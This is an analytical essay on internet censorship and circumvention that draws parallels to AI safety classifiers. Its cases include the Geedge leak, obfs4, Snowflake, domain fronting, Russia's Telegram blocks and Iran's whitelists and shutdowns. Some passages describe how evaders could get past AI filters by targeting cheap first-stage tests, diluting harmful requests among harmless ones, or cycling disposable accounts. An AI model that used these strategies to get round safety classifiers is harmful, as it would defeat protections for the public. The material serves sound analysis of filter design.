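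The code suggests that complexity creates problems for a censor beyond the computing power it requires. Cimpanu quotes the researchers' description of a patchwork that includes code copied from third parties. In one case, an update to the gateway's database of app signatures made a core program restart. Lantern, the proxy network, has published a summary of a leaked bug report in which loading a blocklist of 500,000 website names took about 95 minutes. Geedge responded by switching automatically to a different matching program above 50,000 names. Lantern's summary is a weaker source than the academic analysis, but both are consistent with engineers being short of capacity.

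The leak also indicates how much traffic a censor can ignore. Geedge monitored connections in and out of the Xinjiang region in 2022 and 2023, and *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analyzes its weekly reports from the first seven months of 2023. Traffic to and from foreign countries averaged just over 4% of the total. The share may be higher elsewhere, because people in Xinjiang live under unusually severe surveillance, but a filter that examines only connections leaving the country probably skips most traffic. Batke and Edelson also estimate that only a few percent of people in China use VPNs, including those the state approves so that businesses can reach the foreign services they need.

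### Cheap tests first

AI companies face similar constraints. The Chinese filters suggest that they will first run crude tests that need little computation, apply them selectively, and save more demanding checks for the requests, subjects or customers where they expect trouble. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers already run the lighter test first. If the parallel holds, evaders will concentrate on the first test and learn which features make a request look ordinary, much as Shadowsocks needed only six printable characters to pass the Chinese filter. Subjects that companies don't select for testing will get little protection.

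Companies probably won't copy the censor's practice of blocking a random quarter of what it detects. A censor can miss most connections and still make a proxy useless, because the proxy keeps failing. But somebody who wants instructions for a nerve agent may need only one good answer. AI filters are therefore more likely to select by subject or account than at random. They may also behave differently under heavy load, since a company can delay an answer until the check has finished. A shortage of computing power would then make the service slower or more expensive, but wouldn't necessarily make the filter miss more requests.

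## Statistical detection of disguised traffic

China's 2021 filter caught random-looking traffic because ordinary programs rarely begin a connection with random bytes. A tool that imitates an ordinary program avoids this problem only if the imitation is good enough. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov argued in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013) that no imitation ever will be good enough.

### The trouble with imitation

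"The Parrot Is Dead" examined three research systems. SkypeMorph made Tor traffic look like a Skype video call, CensorSpoofer posed as an internet phone call, and StegoTorus hid data in apparent Skype traffic or in ordinary-looking web documents. SkypeMorph matched the sizes and timing of Skype's packets but left out a second connection that helps control every real Skype call. A censor could check for that connection without any statistics.

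Adding a fake control connection would not have helped much. When Houmansadr and colleagues dropped a few packets from a genuine call, activity on the control connection jumped at once, probably because the two ends were renegotiating the call. When they closed the control connection, the call ended. An imitation would have to reproduce these reactions, respond to every possible error as one particular version of one program does, bugs included, and behave like a typical user in the country where it was used. Skype users in mainland China had a local edition with built-in surveillance, so an imitation of the standard edition would have stood out there.

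Houmansadr and colleagues thought a poor imitation could be worse than none. Recognising ordinary Tor by its traffic patterns takes fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, but a censor could recognise SkypeMorph, which disguises Tor traffic as Skype calls, from a short look at one connection. They recommended running the real program and hiding data inside what it sends, as one system did with the audio of real Skype calls. After reading the paper, Kadianakis (2013), a Tor developer, was "even more doubtful" about imitation and began to consider tools built on a real browser and a real web server.

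### How often genuine traffic fails the test

Houmansadr and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would flag genuine traffic. In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015) tried two of those tests and a third that Dyer and two others on the team had suggested in an earlier paper. Their sample of genuine traffic was nearly a terabyte from their own university, with about 14 million connections.

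One test flags faulty PDFs, because StegoTorus hid data in PDFs that lacked a valid index of their contents. The test would also have flagged 43% of the 10,847 PDFs in the campus traffic, so a censor relying on it would block many ordinary documents. Some of these PDFs came from buggy software, and others were incomplete because browsers often fetch a long document in pieces.

The other two tests did better. One sends odd requests to a suspected web server and compares the replies with those of real servers. StegoTorus's server, for example, reported success when asked for a page that did not exist. Few real servers follow the standards fully either, but only three of 9,320 popular sites replied exactly as StegoTorus did, a false positive rate of 0.03%. The third test, aimed at a different tool, wrongly flagged about 2% to 3.5% of web exchanges.

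Wang and colleagues thus found one of the three tests clearly unusable, which qualifies the 2013 paper more than it refutes it. Imitations differ from the original, but a censor can use a difference only if genuine traffic rarely shows it. An evader can exploit this by imitating common behavior. StegoTorus could have copied the most common set of server replies, which 845 of the popular sites shared, and the same test would then have flagged about 9% of the popular sites. In *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship*, Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton (2016) add that nobody was using the three imitating tools, so the 2013 results may not carry over to tools in real use. Two of these three authors had also worked on the 2015 paper.

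Wang and colleagues built tests for the disguises that Tor users relied on. One measured the randomness of a connection's first packet, six years before China's filter did something similar. It caught every obfs3 and obfs4 connection they generated, with a false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. They also trained decision trees, which sort connections by a short series of comparisons learned from examples. In their best results, the trees recognised 98% of connections made by meek, a Tor disguise that sends data through genuine encrypted web connections, and wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of other traffic. A tool that runs the real protocol can therefore still be detected if it uses the protocol in an unusual way. *Differential Degradation Vulnerabilities in Censorship Circumvention Systems* (Sun and Shmatikov, 2024) describes weaknesses in more recent tools that hide in real applications' channels.

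Decision trees that caught 99% of disguised connections on one computer and network caught as few as 52% on another with a different operating system. In a post to Tor's developers, Winter (2015) doubted that campus traffic, some of it from 2010, resembled a whole country's. Yawning Angel (2015), who developed obfs4, replied that the false positive rate was also significant, given how rare disguised traffic is.

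### The base rate

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is actually forbidden. When it is low, most of the alarms from even a very accurate test are false. The figures in the next two examples are illustrative, except for the 0.6%, which is the estimated false positive rate of China's 2021 rules for traffic on an American campus.

Suppose 100 of a million connections are circumvention traffic, and a test catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.6% of the rest. It would correctly flag 99 connections and wrongly flag about 6,000, so only about 1.6% of its flags would be right.

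If a test catches a share *c* of forbidden connections, wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent ones, and there are *n* innocent connections for each forbidden one, then the share of its flags that are correct is *c* / (*c* + *fn*). When *n* is large, catching more forbidden connections does very little to raise this share. If a test catches 99 of 100 forbidden connections and 1.6% of its flags are correct, catching the last one would add only one correct flag, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise the share of correct flags to about 14%.

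An AI company has the same problem. Suppose 10 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag nine or ten harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in a hundred flagged requests would be harmful.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only refuses the flagged request, it will wrongly refuse one harmless request in a thousand, which it may find acceptable. If it suspends the account, about 99 of every 100 suspended users will have done nothing wrong.

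### Judging servers instead of connections

Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, looked for a detection method that would work despite the low base rate of circumvention traffic. They recorded two weeks of traffic on a university's wireless network in 2022, about 54 million connections to some 600,000 destinations. They added more than six million circumvention connections by running Tor Browser on the same network through obfs4, Snowflake (a newer Tor disguise) and their own variant of obfs4.

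Researchers later rebuilt Wang and colleagues' decision trees. When half of the connections used obfs4, 97% of the best tree's flags were correct, but this fell to 3% when only one in a thousand connections used it. The tree wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary connections overall and 13% of those to rarely used ports. A version tuned by hand to obfs4 raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed more than half of the obfs4 connections and all of those that used a variant of obfs4.

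A neural network given only the sizes and directions of packets detected practically every obfs4 connection and wrongly flagged 0.29% of other connections. But when one connection in a thousand was obfs4, only 26% of the connections it flagged were obfs4. Wails and colleagues think the real proportion of obfs4 connections is even lower.

The researchers then used the classifier to judge destinations instead of single connections. People who use a Tor bridge keep returning to the same address, so a censor can count how many connections to each destination the classifier has examined and how many it has flagged. Once there are enough connections, the censor checks whether the flagged share is closer to what is expected from a bridge or from an innocent server.

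This works because chance errors rarely pile up on one server. In the trials that Wails and colleagues used to set up the method, the network flagged 96% of obfs4 connections and 0.05% of innocent ones. One flag could easily be a mistake, but an innocent server is very unlikely to collect 16 flags in 32 connections. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of connections that is enough:

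*m* ≥ ln(4/α²) / (*c* − *f*)²

Here α is the chance of error that the censor will accept for each server, and *c* and *f* are the shares of forbidden and innocent connections that the test flags. If α is one in a million, the formula gives 32 connections. A much weaker test, which caught 25% of circumvention connections and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the others, would need 530, so it could still identify a server that stayed at one address long enough.

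Wails and colleagues tested the method on 410,911 destinations not used for training. When the censor judged each destination on a single connection, it wrongly flagged more than 1,000. With about 30 connections per destination, the average number of false positives fell below one, and by 38 it reached zero. The method also found all 15 bridges the researchers had set up. It needs at most 14 bits of memory per destination, so memory requirements would not deter a censor.

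The formula assumes that the test's errors are independent, but one false alarm about a server made another more likely. With independent errors, the chance of 16 false alarms in 32 connections would be below one in a billion billion, yet about one innocent destination crossed that threshold in an average run. A server that runs an unusual program probably looks odd every time. Wang and colleagues had seen the same clustering, with fewer than 30% of the wrongly flagged addresses accounting for more than 90% of the false alarms. The errors were independent enough for the method to work on this campus, but a whole country has more kinds of unusual traffic.

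The method also requires many connections to the same address. Most destinations in the campus data received only a few, so the method does not classify them. The researchers did not test it on Snowflake, which has no fixed proxies.

### Disposable proxies

*Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which volunteers outside the censored country run small proxies in their web browsers. A user's program reaches a matching service through an indirect channel that is difficult to block, and the service pairs the user with a volunteer. The two computers then connect using WebRTC, a technology for video and voice calls on the web. When the volunteer closes the browser, the user's program finds another proxy. The server behind the proxies keeps a record of the session, so a download resumes after a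 short pause. In March 2024, Snowflake had about 35,000 users at any one time.

A censor can't gather enough evidence to judge a proxy that disappears after a few connections. Wails and colleagues themselves recommended short-lived proxies as a defense. Bocovich and colleagues say that academics have tended to overestimate traffic analysis, and that their own experience agrees with Tschantz and colleagues' finding that censors prefer simple tests.

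Changing a connection's address does not disguise its content. Wails and colleagues' neural network recognised Snowflake's data connections most easily, with a false positive rate of about 0.006%, because they lasted much longer than most traffic of that type. Censors have also found simpler signs. Russia has twice used the opening messages of Snowflake's connections to block them, and the developers had to change the messages each time. Lantern's *WebRTC-based pluggable transport*, a list of research on such tools, records another round of filtering in Russia that began on March 30, 2026.

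A censor could collect evidence about the user instead of the proxy. Wails and colleagues left this for future research and warned that a user's ordinary browsing might hide the circumvention.

### Judging accounts over time

An AI company would have to pool evidence from each account's requests. Nearly every connection to a bridge is circumvention, but a user can mix harmful and harmless requests in any proportion. Suppose again that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and that its errors are independent. An innocent user who made ten requests would have about a one in eight million chance of getting three or more flags, so three flags would be strong evidence. Over 300 requests, the chance would rise to about one in 280, and a company with millions of customers would wrongly suspect thousands of them. An evader can therefore weaken the evidence by asking many harmless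 questions between the harmful ones.

False alarms will also cluster on some people. A virologist may set off a biology classifier every week, much as a censor repeatedly mistakes a server with an unusual program for a bridge. Counting flags would make the company more confident in the same mistake. It would need other evidence about these users, such as an identity check.

Short-lived accounts would defeat the method, as Snowflake's proxies do. If someone sends 30 harmful requests from 30 new accounts, the company has only one observation per account and must again judge each message on its own. The evader would lose the conversation history but could paste earlier answers into the next account, where the classifier would scan them again. The company could try to link the accounts through a shared payment card or internet address, which would force the evader to replace those too.

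The research on disguised traffic predicts that AI companies will identify evaders more accurately by judging accounts over time than by judging single messages, as long as accounts are hard to replace. The advantage should be largest when an evader needs many answers over a long project. It will be small when accounts are free and anonymous, or when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

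## Domain fronting and the blocking of Telegram in Russia

Obfs4 disguises a connection, and Snowflake replaces its proxies faster than a censor can collect evidence on them. Domain fronting works even if the censor knows exactly where the proxy is, because blocking the proxy would also block a large cloud service that people and businesses in the country use. It therefore directly tests whether collateral damage protects evaders. Russia provided a second test when it tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, gave up in 2020, and blocked it far more effectively in 2026.

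### Two names in one connection

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google deliver many customers' websites from the same shared servers. A browser that opens a secure page on one of these servers names the website twice. The first name is in the greeting that sets up the encryption, which anyone along the route can read. The second is in the request itself, which only the cloud company can decrypt. The two names normally match, but domain fronting makes them differ:

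1. The user's program connects to the cloud service and names a popular site, such as google.com, in its greeting.
2. The censor reads that name and lets the connection through.
3. Inside the encrypted connection, the program asks for a different site on the same service.
4. The cloud service decrypts the request and forwards it to that site, which is really a proxy.
5. The proxy fetches the blocked page and sends it back the same way.

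moxie0 (2018), in *A letter from Amazon*, a post for the encrypted messaging app Signal, explains why this worked. Google and Amazon set up encryption in one layer of their systems and processed requests in another, so a connection opened for one site could carry a request for another. Unlike a Tor bridge, a fronted proxy has no address that its operators must keep secret, so a censor gains nothing by posing as an ordinary user.

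### Tor's meek

Fifield named domain fronting and built meek, Tor's version of it. Meek splits a user's traffic into pieces of up to a few kilobytes and sends each one as a web request. Because a web server can only answer requests, meek sends empty ones at intervals to collect any data waiting for the user. It relays its connections through a hidden copy of a real browser so that its greeting doesn't identify it to censors the way Tor's did in 2011.

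Meek reached the standard Tor Browser in October 2014, and by early 2015 about 2,000 people were using it at any one time. That April, Fifield found that one component was opening a new connection for every request. After he fixed it, the number of users rose to 6,000 within two weeks. It briefly reached 15,000 in early 2016 before settling at about 10,000.

The cloud companies charged about $1,500 for this traffic in 2014, $17,400 in 2015 and $26,100 in 2016. Google contributed $500 a month and Microsoft gave a research grant, but in May 2015 meek's operators began deliberately slowing the service to reduce its use. The number of users peaked at 15,000 right after they relaxed the limits, which suggests that cost restricted meek's use more than censorship did.

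Most of meek's interruptions had causes other than censorship. In autumn 2015, an expired security certificate and the mistakes that followed disabled the Amazon route for more than a month. In May 2016, Google suspended meek's account, and the Google route stayed closed. Google did not answer Fifield's questions. He later learned that the hacking group APT29 had been using meek to hide its malware's communications.

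Censors did sometimes block services used for domain fronting. China blocked all Google services in June 2014, before meek's launch. Fifield had thought such a block would cause too much disruption for any censor to keep it up. He suspects China did it because Google decided to encrypt searches, which stopped the firewall from filtering them by keyword. China could probably also do without Google more easily than GitHub, because it had its own search engines, such as Baidu. In January 2016 the firewall blocked the address of a Microsoft server that meek used, which also cut off thousands of other sites. The block lasted about four days, until the server moved to a new address, which the firewall did not block.

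A narrower test can avoid most of this damage. In 2016, a firewall made by the company Cyberoam blocked connections only if they both named one of meek's three front sites and had the greeting of Firefox 38, the browser version that meek used. By then that version had 0.38% of the desktop market, so few other users lost access to those sites.

### Running up the bill

GreatFire, the group that monitored the blocking of GitHub, used cloud services to publish copies of blocked news sites. *Collateral Freedom* (Bateyko, 2019) describes how the strategy of the same name relied on the many Chinese companies that use Amazon's CloudFront, which hosted the copies. The censor would have to tolerate the copies or cut those companies off.

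On March 16, 2015, GreatFire noticed that someone was flooding its rented servers with requests. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) traced the attack to equipment alongside the Great Firewall. According to several technical reports, the attackers inserted a malicious script into connections to Baidu, which made visitors' browsers send requests to GreatFire's servers. The Associated Press (2015) reported that the flood was costing GreatFire up to $30,000 a day in traffic charges, which Amazon had not said at the time whether it would waive. Two days at that rate would have cost more than all the bills Fifield recorded for meek in over three years.

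The attack on the cloud servers stopped on March 25 and moved to GreatFire's pages on GitHub, where it continued until April 7, according to measurements by Google (2015). In a news report reposted as *Hackers attack GreatFire.org* (MCLC Resource Center, 2015), the group's founder was confident that China would not cut off infrastructure it knew to be valuable. But the attackers had found a way to hurt GreatFire without blocking this infrastructure for everyone else in China.

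Censors could also pressure the companies that provided domain fronting. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, GreatFire said that China's internet regulator had pressed GreatFire's technology partners to stop working with it. Cloudflare, another large delivery network, ended domain fronting the same year by requiring the two names in a connection to match. Fifield links this decision to the publicity from a Wall Street Journal article about fronting, which had quoted Cloudflare's chief executive shortly before the attack on GreatFire.

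### Google and Amazon withdraw

On April 13, 2018, Tor's developers noticed that fronting through Google had stopped working. Google said in a statement reprinted by CircleID (2018) that fronting was a quirk of its software, that it had "never been a supported feature", and that a planned update had removed it. The digital rights group Access Now counted about a dozen tools that had relied at least partly on fronting.

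Signal, one of them, had used fronting for a year and a half to stay available in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the governments blocked Signal but were not willing to block google.com. In early 2018, campaigners asked Google to allow fronting from Iran too. According to moxie0, the request made Google's leadership more aware of fronting and started a discussion about whether the company wanted to provide cover for sites that entire countries wanted to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would end.

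Signal then planned to front through Souq.com, which Amazon owned, and Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account for using the domain without permission. Amazon also decided to prevent fronting across CloudFront. In *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests*, Amazon Web Services justified the change by saying that malware uses the technique and that no customer wants a stranger masquerading as its website. CloudFront now checks that the same account owns both the certificate used for the connection and the site named in the request. In *Amazon is killing domain fronting too*, Finkel (2018) pointed out to other developers that this left Tor with only Microsoft for fronting.

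The Next Web (2018) reported a suspicion that Google had given in to Russia, which was then blocking millions of cloud addresses to stop Telegram. The dates make this less likely, because Russia began its block on April 16, three days after Tor's developers noticed Google's change. Amazon announced its decision later that month, so Russian pressure could have influenced it, though Amazon did not mention any.

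The companies had enough reason to end domain fronting without a threat from Moscow. Even in 2016, meek's most expensive full year, its Amazon bill was only about $14,200. A government that blocked CloudFront to stop meek would have cut off Amazon's other customers in that country, and Amazon would have had to answer their complaints. Evaders were using those customers as a shield without asking or paying them. In *Two kinds of censorship resistance*, nullchinchilla argues that any such method is only as resistant to censorship as the third party it depends on. In the four countries where Signal used Google, the threat of collateral damage deterred the censors, but they got what they wanted when Google ended domain fronting.

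### Russia's first attempt

Russia blocked Telegram in 2018 after its founder, Pavel Durov, refused to give the authorities the means to read users' messages. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked those addresses in bulk, more than 18 million of them according to The Next Web. According to Fortune (2020), the blocks accidentally knocked out the two companies' cloud services in Russia, along with the websites of universities and national media.

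The blocks did not stop Telegram. Its Russian users doubled to 30 million during the ban, and senior Kremlin officials kept using it. In 2020, coronavirus task forces in many regions chose Telegram for their daily updates. That April, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, conceded that, despite the court ruling, the situation was "de facto" different, NDTV reported.

Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on June 18, 2020. Its statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russia gives up and unblocks Telegram* (2020), commended Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. But Durov had already said in late 2018 that he was willing to hand over the internet addresses and phone numbers of terrorist suspects. Roskomnadzor's leadership had also changed in March, which may have made it easier to abandon a policy that had already failed.

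The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears that collateral damage protects a service from blocking. Russia did not back down when the universities lost their websites. It kept the ban formally in force for two years, then gave up on a block that was not working. Collateral damage helped Telegram mainly by making a complete block impractical, since Russia would have had to block still more of the cloud to catch every new address.

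### Better equipment and a domestic messenger

By 2025 Russia had other ways to restrict Telegram. A 2019 law had allowed the state to install traffic-inspection equipment across the country's networks, and DFRLab's *The domestic Russian 'super-app' that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) puts the budget at more than half a billion dollars. Equipment that recognises Telegram's traffic can slow or block the app without cutting off everyone else who uses the same cloud.

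It also let the authorities proceed in steps. They began restricting calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025 and partially blocked both apps that October, according to bne IntelliNews. In February 2026 they slowed Telegram nationwide, and the Kremlin confirmed that it had blocked WhatsApp and recommended Max, a state-backed messenger, instead, according to Reuters' *Kremlin confirms that Russia has blocked WhatsApp* (2026). They fully blocked Telegram in April. OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that Telegram's availability to users without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of that month.

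The messenger Max is made by VK, a Russian internet company that has become the Kremlin's main contractor for domestic online services. Since September 2025, Russia has required phones sold there to come with Max installed. The authorities have ordered banks to stop contacting clients through Telegram and WhatsApp, and a new law requires property managers to use Max with tenants. In July 2026 the large mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Max is also expected to keep working during internet disruptions, when mobile networks may allow only whitelisted services.

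The Moscow Times (2025) and Meduza (2026) both cite the newspaper Kommersant for the monthly audiences before and after the blocks:

| Messenger | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 97 million | 63.5 million |
| Telegram | 91 million | 75.7 million |
| Max | 32.2 million | 86.2 million |

Monthly figures understate the change because they count anyone who opened an app even once. www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026) reports that between January and May 2026 Telegram's daily reach fell by 49.3%, to 40.2 million people, and WhatsApp's by 43%, to 25.6 million. Durov, however, claimed about 65 million daily users in Russia after the block. The figures for Max also conflict, since www1.ru gives it 87 million daily users in June, slightly more than the table gives for the whole month. Still, the contrast with 2018 is clear, because Telegram doubled its audience during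 the first ban but lost a large part of its daily audience during the second.

### The damage returns

More precise equipment did not eliminate collateral damage. Russians turned to VPNs to keep using Telegram. In March 2026 they downloaded the five most popular ones 9.2 million times from Google's app store, 14 times as often as a year earlier. To block Telegram completely, the authorities now had to block VPNs too, which other people and businesses also used.

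Blocking VPNs without disrupting other services proved difficult. In early April, outages left public transport unable to collect fares and pushed some businesses to accept only cash. The Washington Examiner (2026) blamed the government's attempt to block VPNs. The same month, banks and large online shops began following the regulator's instructions to turn away visitors using VPNs. *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, notes that traffic to Wildberries, the country's largest online retailer, fell by 10% at the same time.

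Some of the damage reached the government. Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, though price rises, taxes and the war probably contributed. *'Nothing works'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported complaints from pro-war reporters and regional governors, who rarely criticise the state. Putin told lawmakers in April that relying only on bans was "counterproductive", but the blocks on Telegram and WhatsApp stayed. In July, Peskov said that talks about restoring Telegram were continuing but that Telegram was not very active in them (Черников, *Россия продолжает переговоры о разблокировке Telegram*). By December, Telegram's overdue Russian fines had passed 59 million roubles, about $700,000, according to *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (ComNews, 2026).

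Russia may have accepted much greater losses than in 2018 partly because it had a domestic alternative, Max. Fifield had noted in 2017 that a censor can block a foreign service more easily when a domestic replacement exists. DFRLab cites an investigation by The Insider, a Russian news outlet, which found that Max had not become a viable alternative to Telegram by the time of the planned block. Even loyal officials distrusted it enough to keep it on a separate phone. But a partial substitute may have been enough, because it let banks, schools and landlords keep reaching people. The inspection equipment and Max arrived within a few years of each other, so their effects can't be separated in the Russian case. The war may also have mattered, since it gave the Kremlin a security argument for accepting losses that it might have avoided in peacetime.

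Max, VK's substitute for Telegram, is expensive. Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *How the Kremlin Turned Tech Whiz-Kid VK Into a Loss-Making State Corporation* that VK lost 96 billion roubles in 2024 and needed another 112 billion from its shareholders in 2025 to stay afloat, and attributes much of the trouble to the company's work for the state. Max also depends on foreign intermediaries. Apple removed it from its app store in June 2026, citing sanctions, and The Moscow Times (2026) quotes a Russian minister's complaint that this affected more than 20 million iPhone users. Meduza (2026) reported that Google followed in July, three days after the European Union imposed sanctions on VK. The removals made the block on Telegram more disruptive again, and some members of Russia's parliament proposed lifting it because people near the front were having trouble receiving warnings of attacks, according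 to Економічна правда's *У російській Думі розповіли про вплив санкцій на додаток Мах*.

### Whoever pays for overblocking

The prospect of collateral damage protected evaders as long as the censor had no substitute for what it would lose and nobody was pressuring the intermediary. Google was willing to carry Signal's traffic only until its managers considered the risk, and Russia could do without Telegram more easily once it had Max as a substitute. Even when both conditions held, the protection was never certain, as Bateyko warned after the costly internet shutdowns of 2018.

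How strict an AI filter stays will probably depend on who loses money when it overblocks. If a filter wrongly refuses paying customers who can switch to a competitor, the AI company loses revenue and has a reason to loosen it. Complaints are therefore likely to matter most when they come from customers who spend a lot. Filters are likely to stay strict for longer where the people they wrongly block spend little or have no alternative.

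Max kept users on a service the Russian state could control, whereas a competitor's model draws customers away from the company that runs the filter. Fallback to a weaker model is more like Max, because it keeps wrongly blocked customers with the company and so lets the company run a stricter filter on its best model.

Businesses that build products on another company's model are in much the same position as Google was in with Signal. A user who evades the filter brings in little money and could cause the business to lose access to the model. Businesses will probably drop such users as soon as they notice them, even if their own customers have no complaint about the filter.

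## Whitelists and shutdowns in Iran and Russia

A strict whitelist permits only traffic the censor recognises. It blocks tools such as obfs4, which make traffic look random, so evaders have to imitate permitted traffic or hide inside it. It also blocks every harmless program the censor overlooked or didn't know about.

Strict whitelists were rare at first. Tschantz and colleagues surveyed real censors in 2016 and noted only two, in Tunisia in 2009 and in Iran in 2013.

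### Ports in Tunisia, protocols in Iran

Tunisia whitelisted ports, the numbers that tell a computer which program should receive incoming data. In the summer of 2009 it filtered every port except 80, which websites use for unencrypted pages, and 443, which they use for encrypted ones, according to Dingledine and Appelbaum in *How governments have tried to block Tor*, a set of slides from the Tor Project. It also closed port 443 to people the authorities disliked. Those people could reach a Tor bridge on port 80, but their software could not make its first contact with the main network, so Tor set up a directory server that worked on port 80. This whitelist was easy to satisfy because any program can use any port.

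Iran's version in 2013 checked the traffic itself. In *Internet Censorship in Iran*, Aryan, Aryan and Halderman (2013) report tests from one computer at a major Iranian provider in April and May, before the June 14 presidential election. Web downloads used 85% to 89% of the available bandwidth, while downloads over SSH, a protocol administrators use to control remote computers and move files, used about 15%.

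The researchers then scrambled the SSH traffic so that the censor could not recognise it. The speed fell to nearly zero after about 60 seconds, and no download finished. Scrambled web traffic did about as badly, although ordinary web traffic was fast. The firewall was apparently slowing everything it didn't recognise. A blacklist would not explain these results, because the scrambling had removed anything a blacklist could match. Shortly after the election, all of these connections ran at about 82% of full bandwidth.

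### The protocol filter of 2020

Around the parliamentary election of February 21, 2020, Iran introduced a filter that cut unrecognised connections instead of slowing them. Bock, Fax and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Evading Censorship-in-Depth*, studied it from six places in Iran. They repeatedly sent the word "test" to every port on their own servers abroad and noted which connections were cut. The filter cut connections only on ports 53, 80 and 443. On those ports it allowed only DNS, which looks up the addresses of websites, and the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS.

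Iran's whitelist filter examined the first two packets from the user. If neither matched a permitted protocol, it dropped everything the user sent for 60 seconds, and each further packet restarted the 60-second period. Iran's ordinary censorship equipment could inspect the three permitted protocols, so the whitelist limited traffic to protocols that the existing blacklist could filter.

Bock and colleagues also requested the 20,000 most popular websites, first normally and then with each request broken into pieces too small for the filter to recognise. About 18% of the addresses triggered the filter in at least eight of ten rounds. The researchers could not find out why Iran had chosen those addresses.

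Ordinary browsing mostly continued. *Iran: A New Model for Censorship* (2020), a post from the project behind the study's evasion software, describes the filter as an attempt to avoid collateral damage. Iran could disrupt the protocols of proxies in Amazon's cloud without disrupting websites hosted there. The filter still disrupted some harmless traffic. It did not recognize two of the less common HTTP commands, and a mistake in its DNS rule meant that a program making several lookups over one connection could lose all but the first.

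Evaders now had to imitate permitted traffic, but a crude imitation was enough. A packet that began "GET testing123" passed as a web request. A packet with the right length and the right first five bytes passed as HTTPS even if the rest was junk, and tools that already used HTTPS's encryption probably needed no change. Geneva, the researchers' software for developing evasion methods by trial and error, also found two methods in under two hours, one of which was to send nine copies of a packet that normally completes the opening of a connection.

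A whitelist that allows ordinary web traffic may last for years. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports that Iran's network forwarded only the same three protocols, although the filter may not have run continuously in between.

### Iran's shutdowns

Iran has also blocked nearly all internet traffic across its border, for longer each time. The table combines the histories in Aceto, Persico and Pescapè's *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026).

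| Shutdown | Length | What stayed reachable |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Limited access, particularly to the domestic network |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks of nightly cuts | Fixed lines, and mobile service by day |
| June 2025 | 1 to 2 weeks | Selected domestic services and about 10% of international traffic |
| January 2026 | 17 days | At first almost nothing, even inside Iran |
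| March to May 2026 | 86 days | The domestic network and a trace of international traffic |

During its 2019 shutdown, Iran withdrew many of the announcements that tell other networks how to reach Iranian addresses, and anyone monitoring the internet's routes could see the change. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, it left most of the announcements in place and discarded the traffic at the state telecom company's international gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80% to 88% of Iran's address blocks were still announced in those two years, so anyone monitoring only the routes would have missed both shutdowns.

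In the June 2025 shutdown, during the war with Israel, Iran still relied partly on a whitelist, combining a list of permitted protocols with false DNS answers and packet inspection. The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. According to Aceto and colleagues, international traffic fell by about 90%, but a coordinated effort by groups that support circumvention let millions of Iranians keep partial access to the outside internet.

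During nationwide protests in January 2026, the Iranian authorities left much less permitted traffic for circumvention tools to imitate. On January 8 they cut international traffic to nearly zero in a little over two hours. They also shut off the domestic network, landlines and the privileged SIM cards that normally give selected people better access.

The spring shutdown was longer and more selective. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it from March 1 but saw signs of partial enforcement on February 28, which probably explains why Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, counts 88 days. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell from its usual level of about 935,000 to about 10,000. Those they could still reach behind the gateway belonged mostly to mobile operators' core systems, the state backbone and the gateway itself. They say the domestic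 National Information Network makes long shutdowns possible by keeping government and critical services running while international traffic is blocked. They could not observe that network from outside, so it is less certain how well it worked for ordinary people.

There is little evidence of how many people got around the spring shutdown. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level to more than 75%, while internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels. Some users evidently had a connection, but they could have been exempt institutions, and the transaction data do not show whether households could use their wallets.

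Satellite internet bypasses the gateway. On September 30, 2026, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if SpaceX's Starlink spread widely, Iran could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Few governments could tolerate a national power cut for long. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collects several versions of Hakami's remark.

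Internet access in Iran did not return to its earlier state when the shutdown ended. In June, users told Habibinia (*This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, 2026) that connections were slower than before and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely difficult to reach even with a VPN.

### Russia's approved sites

Russia has whitelisted destinations instead of protocols. In September 2025 its digital ministry published a first list of services that should keep working when the authorities restrict mobile internet. The list includes the state services portal, Yandex, VK, Max and the largest online shops. People can still pay, shop and use government services, so a restriction can last longer before it causes serious disruption.

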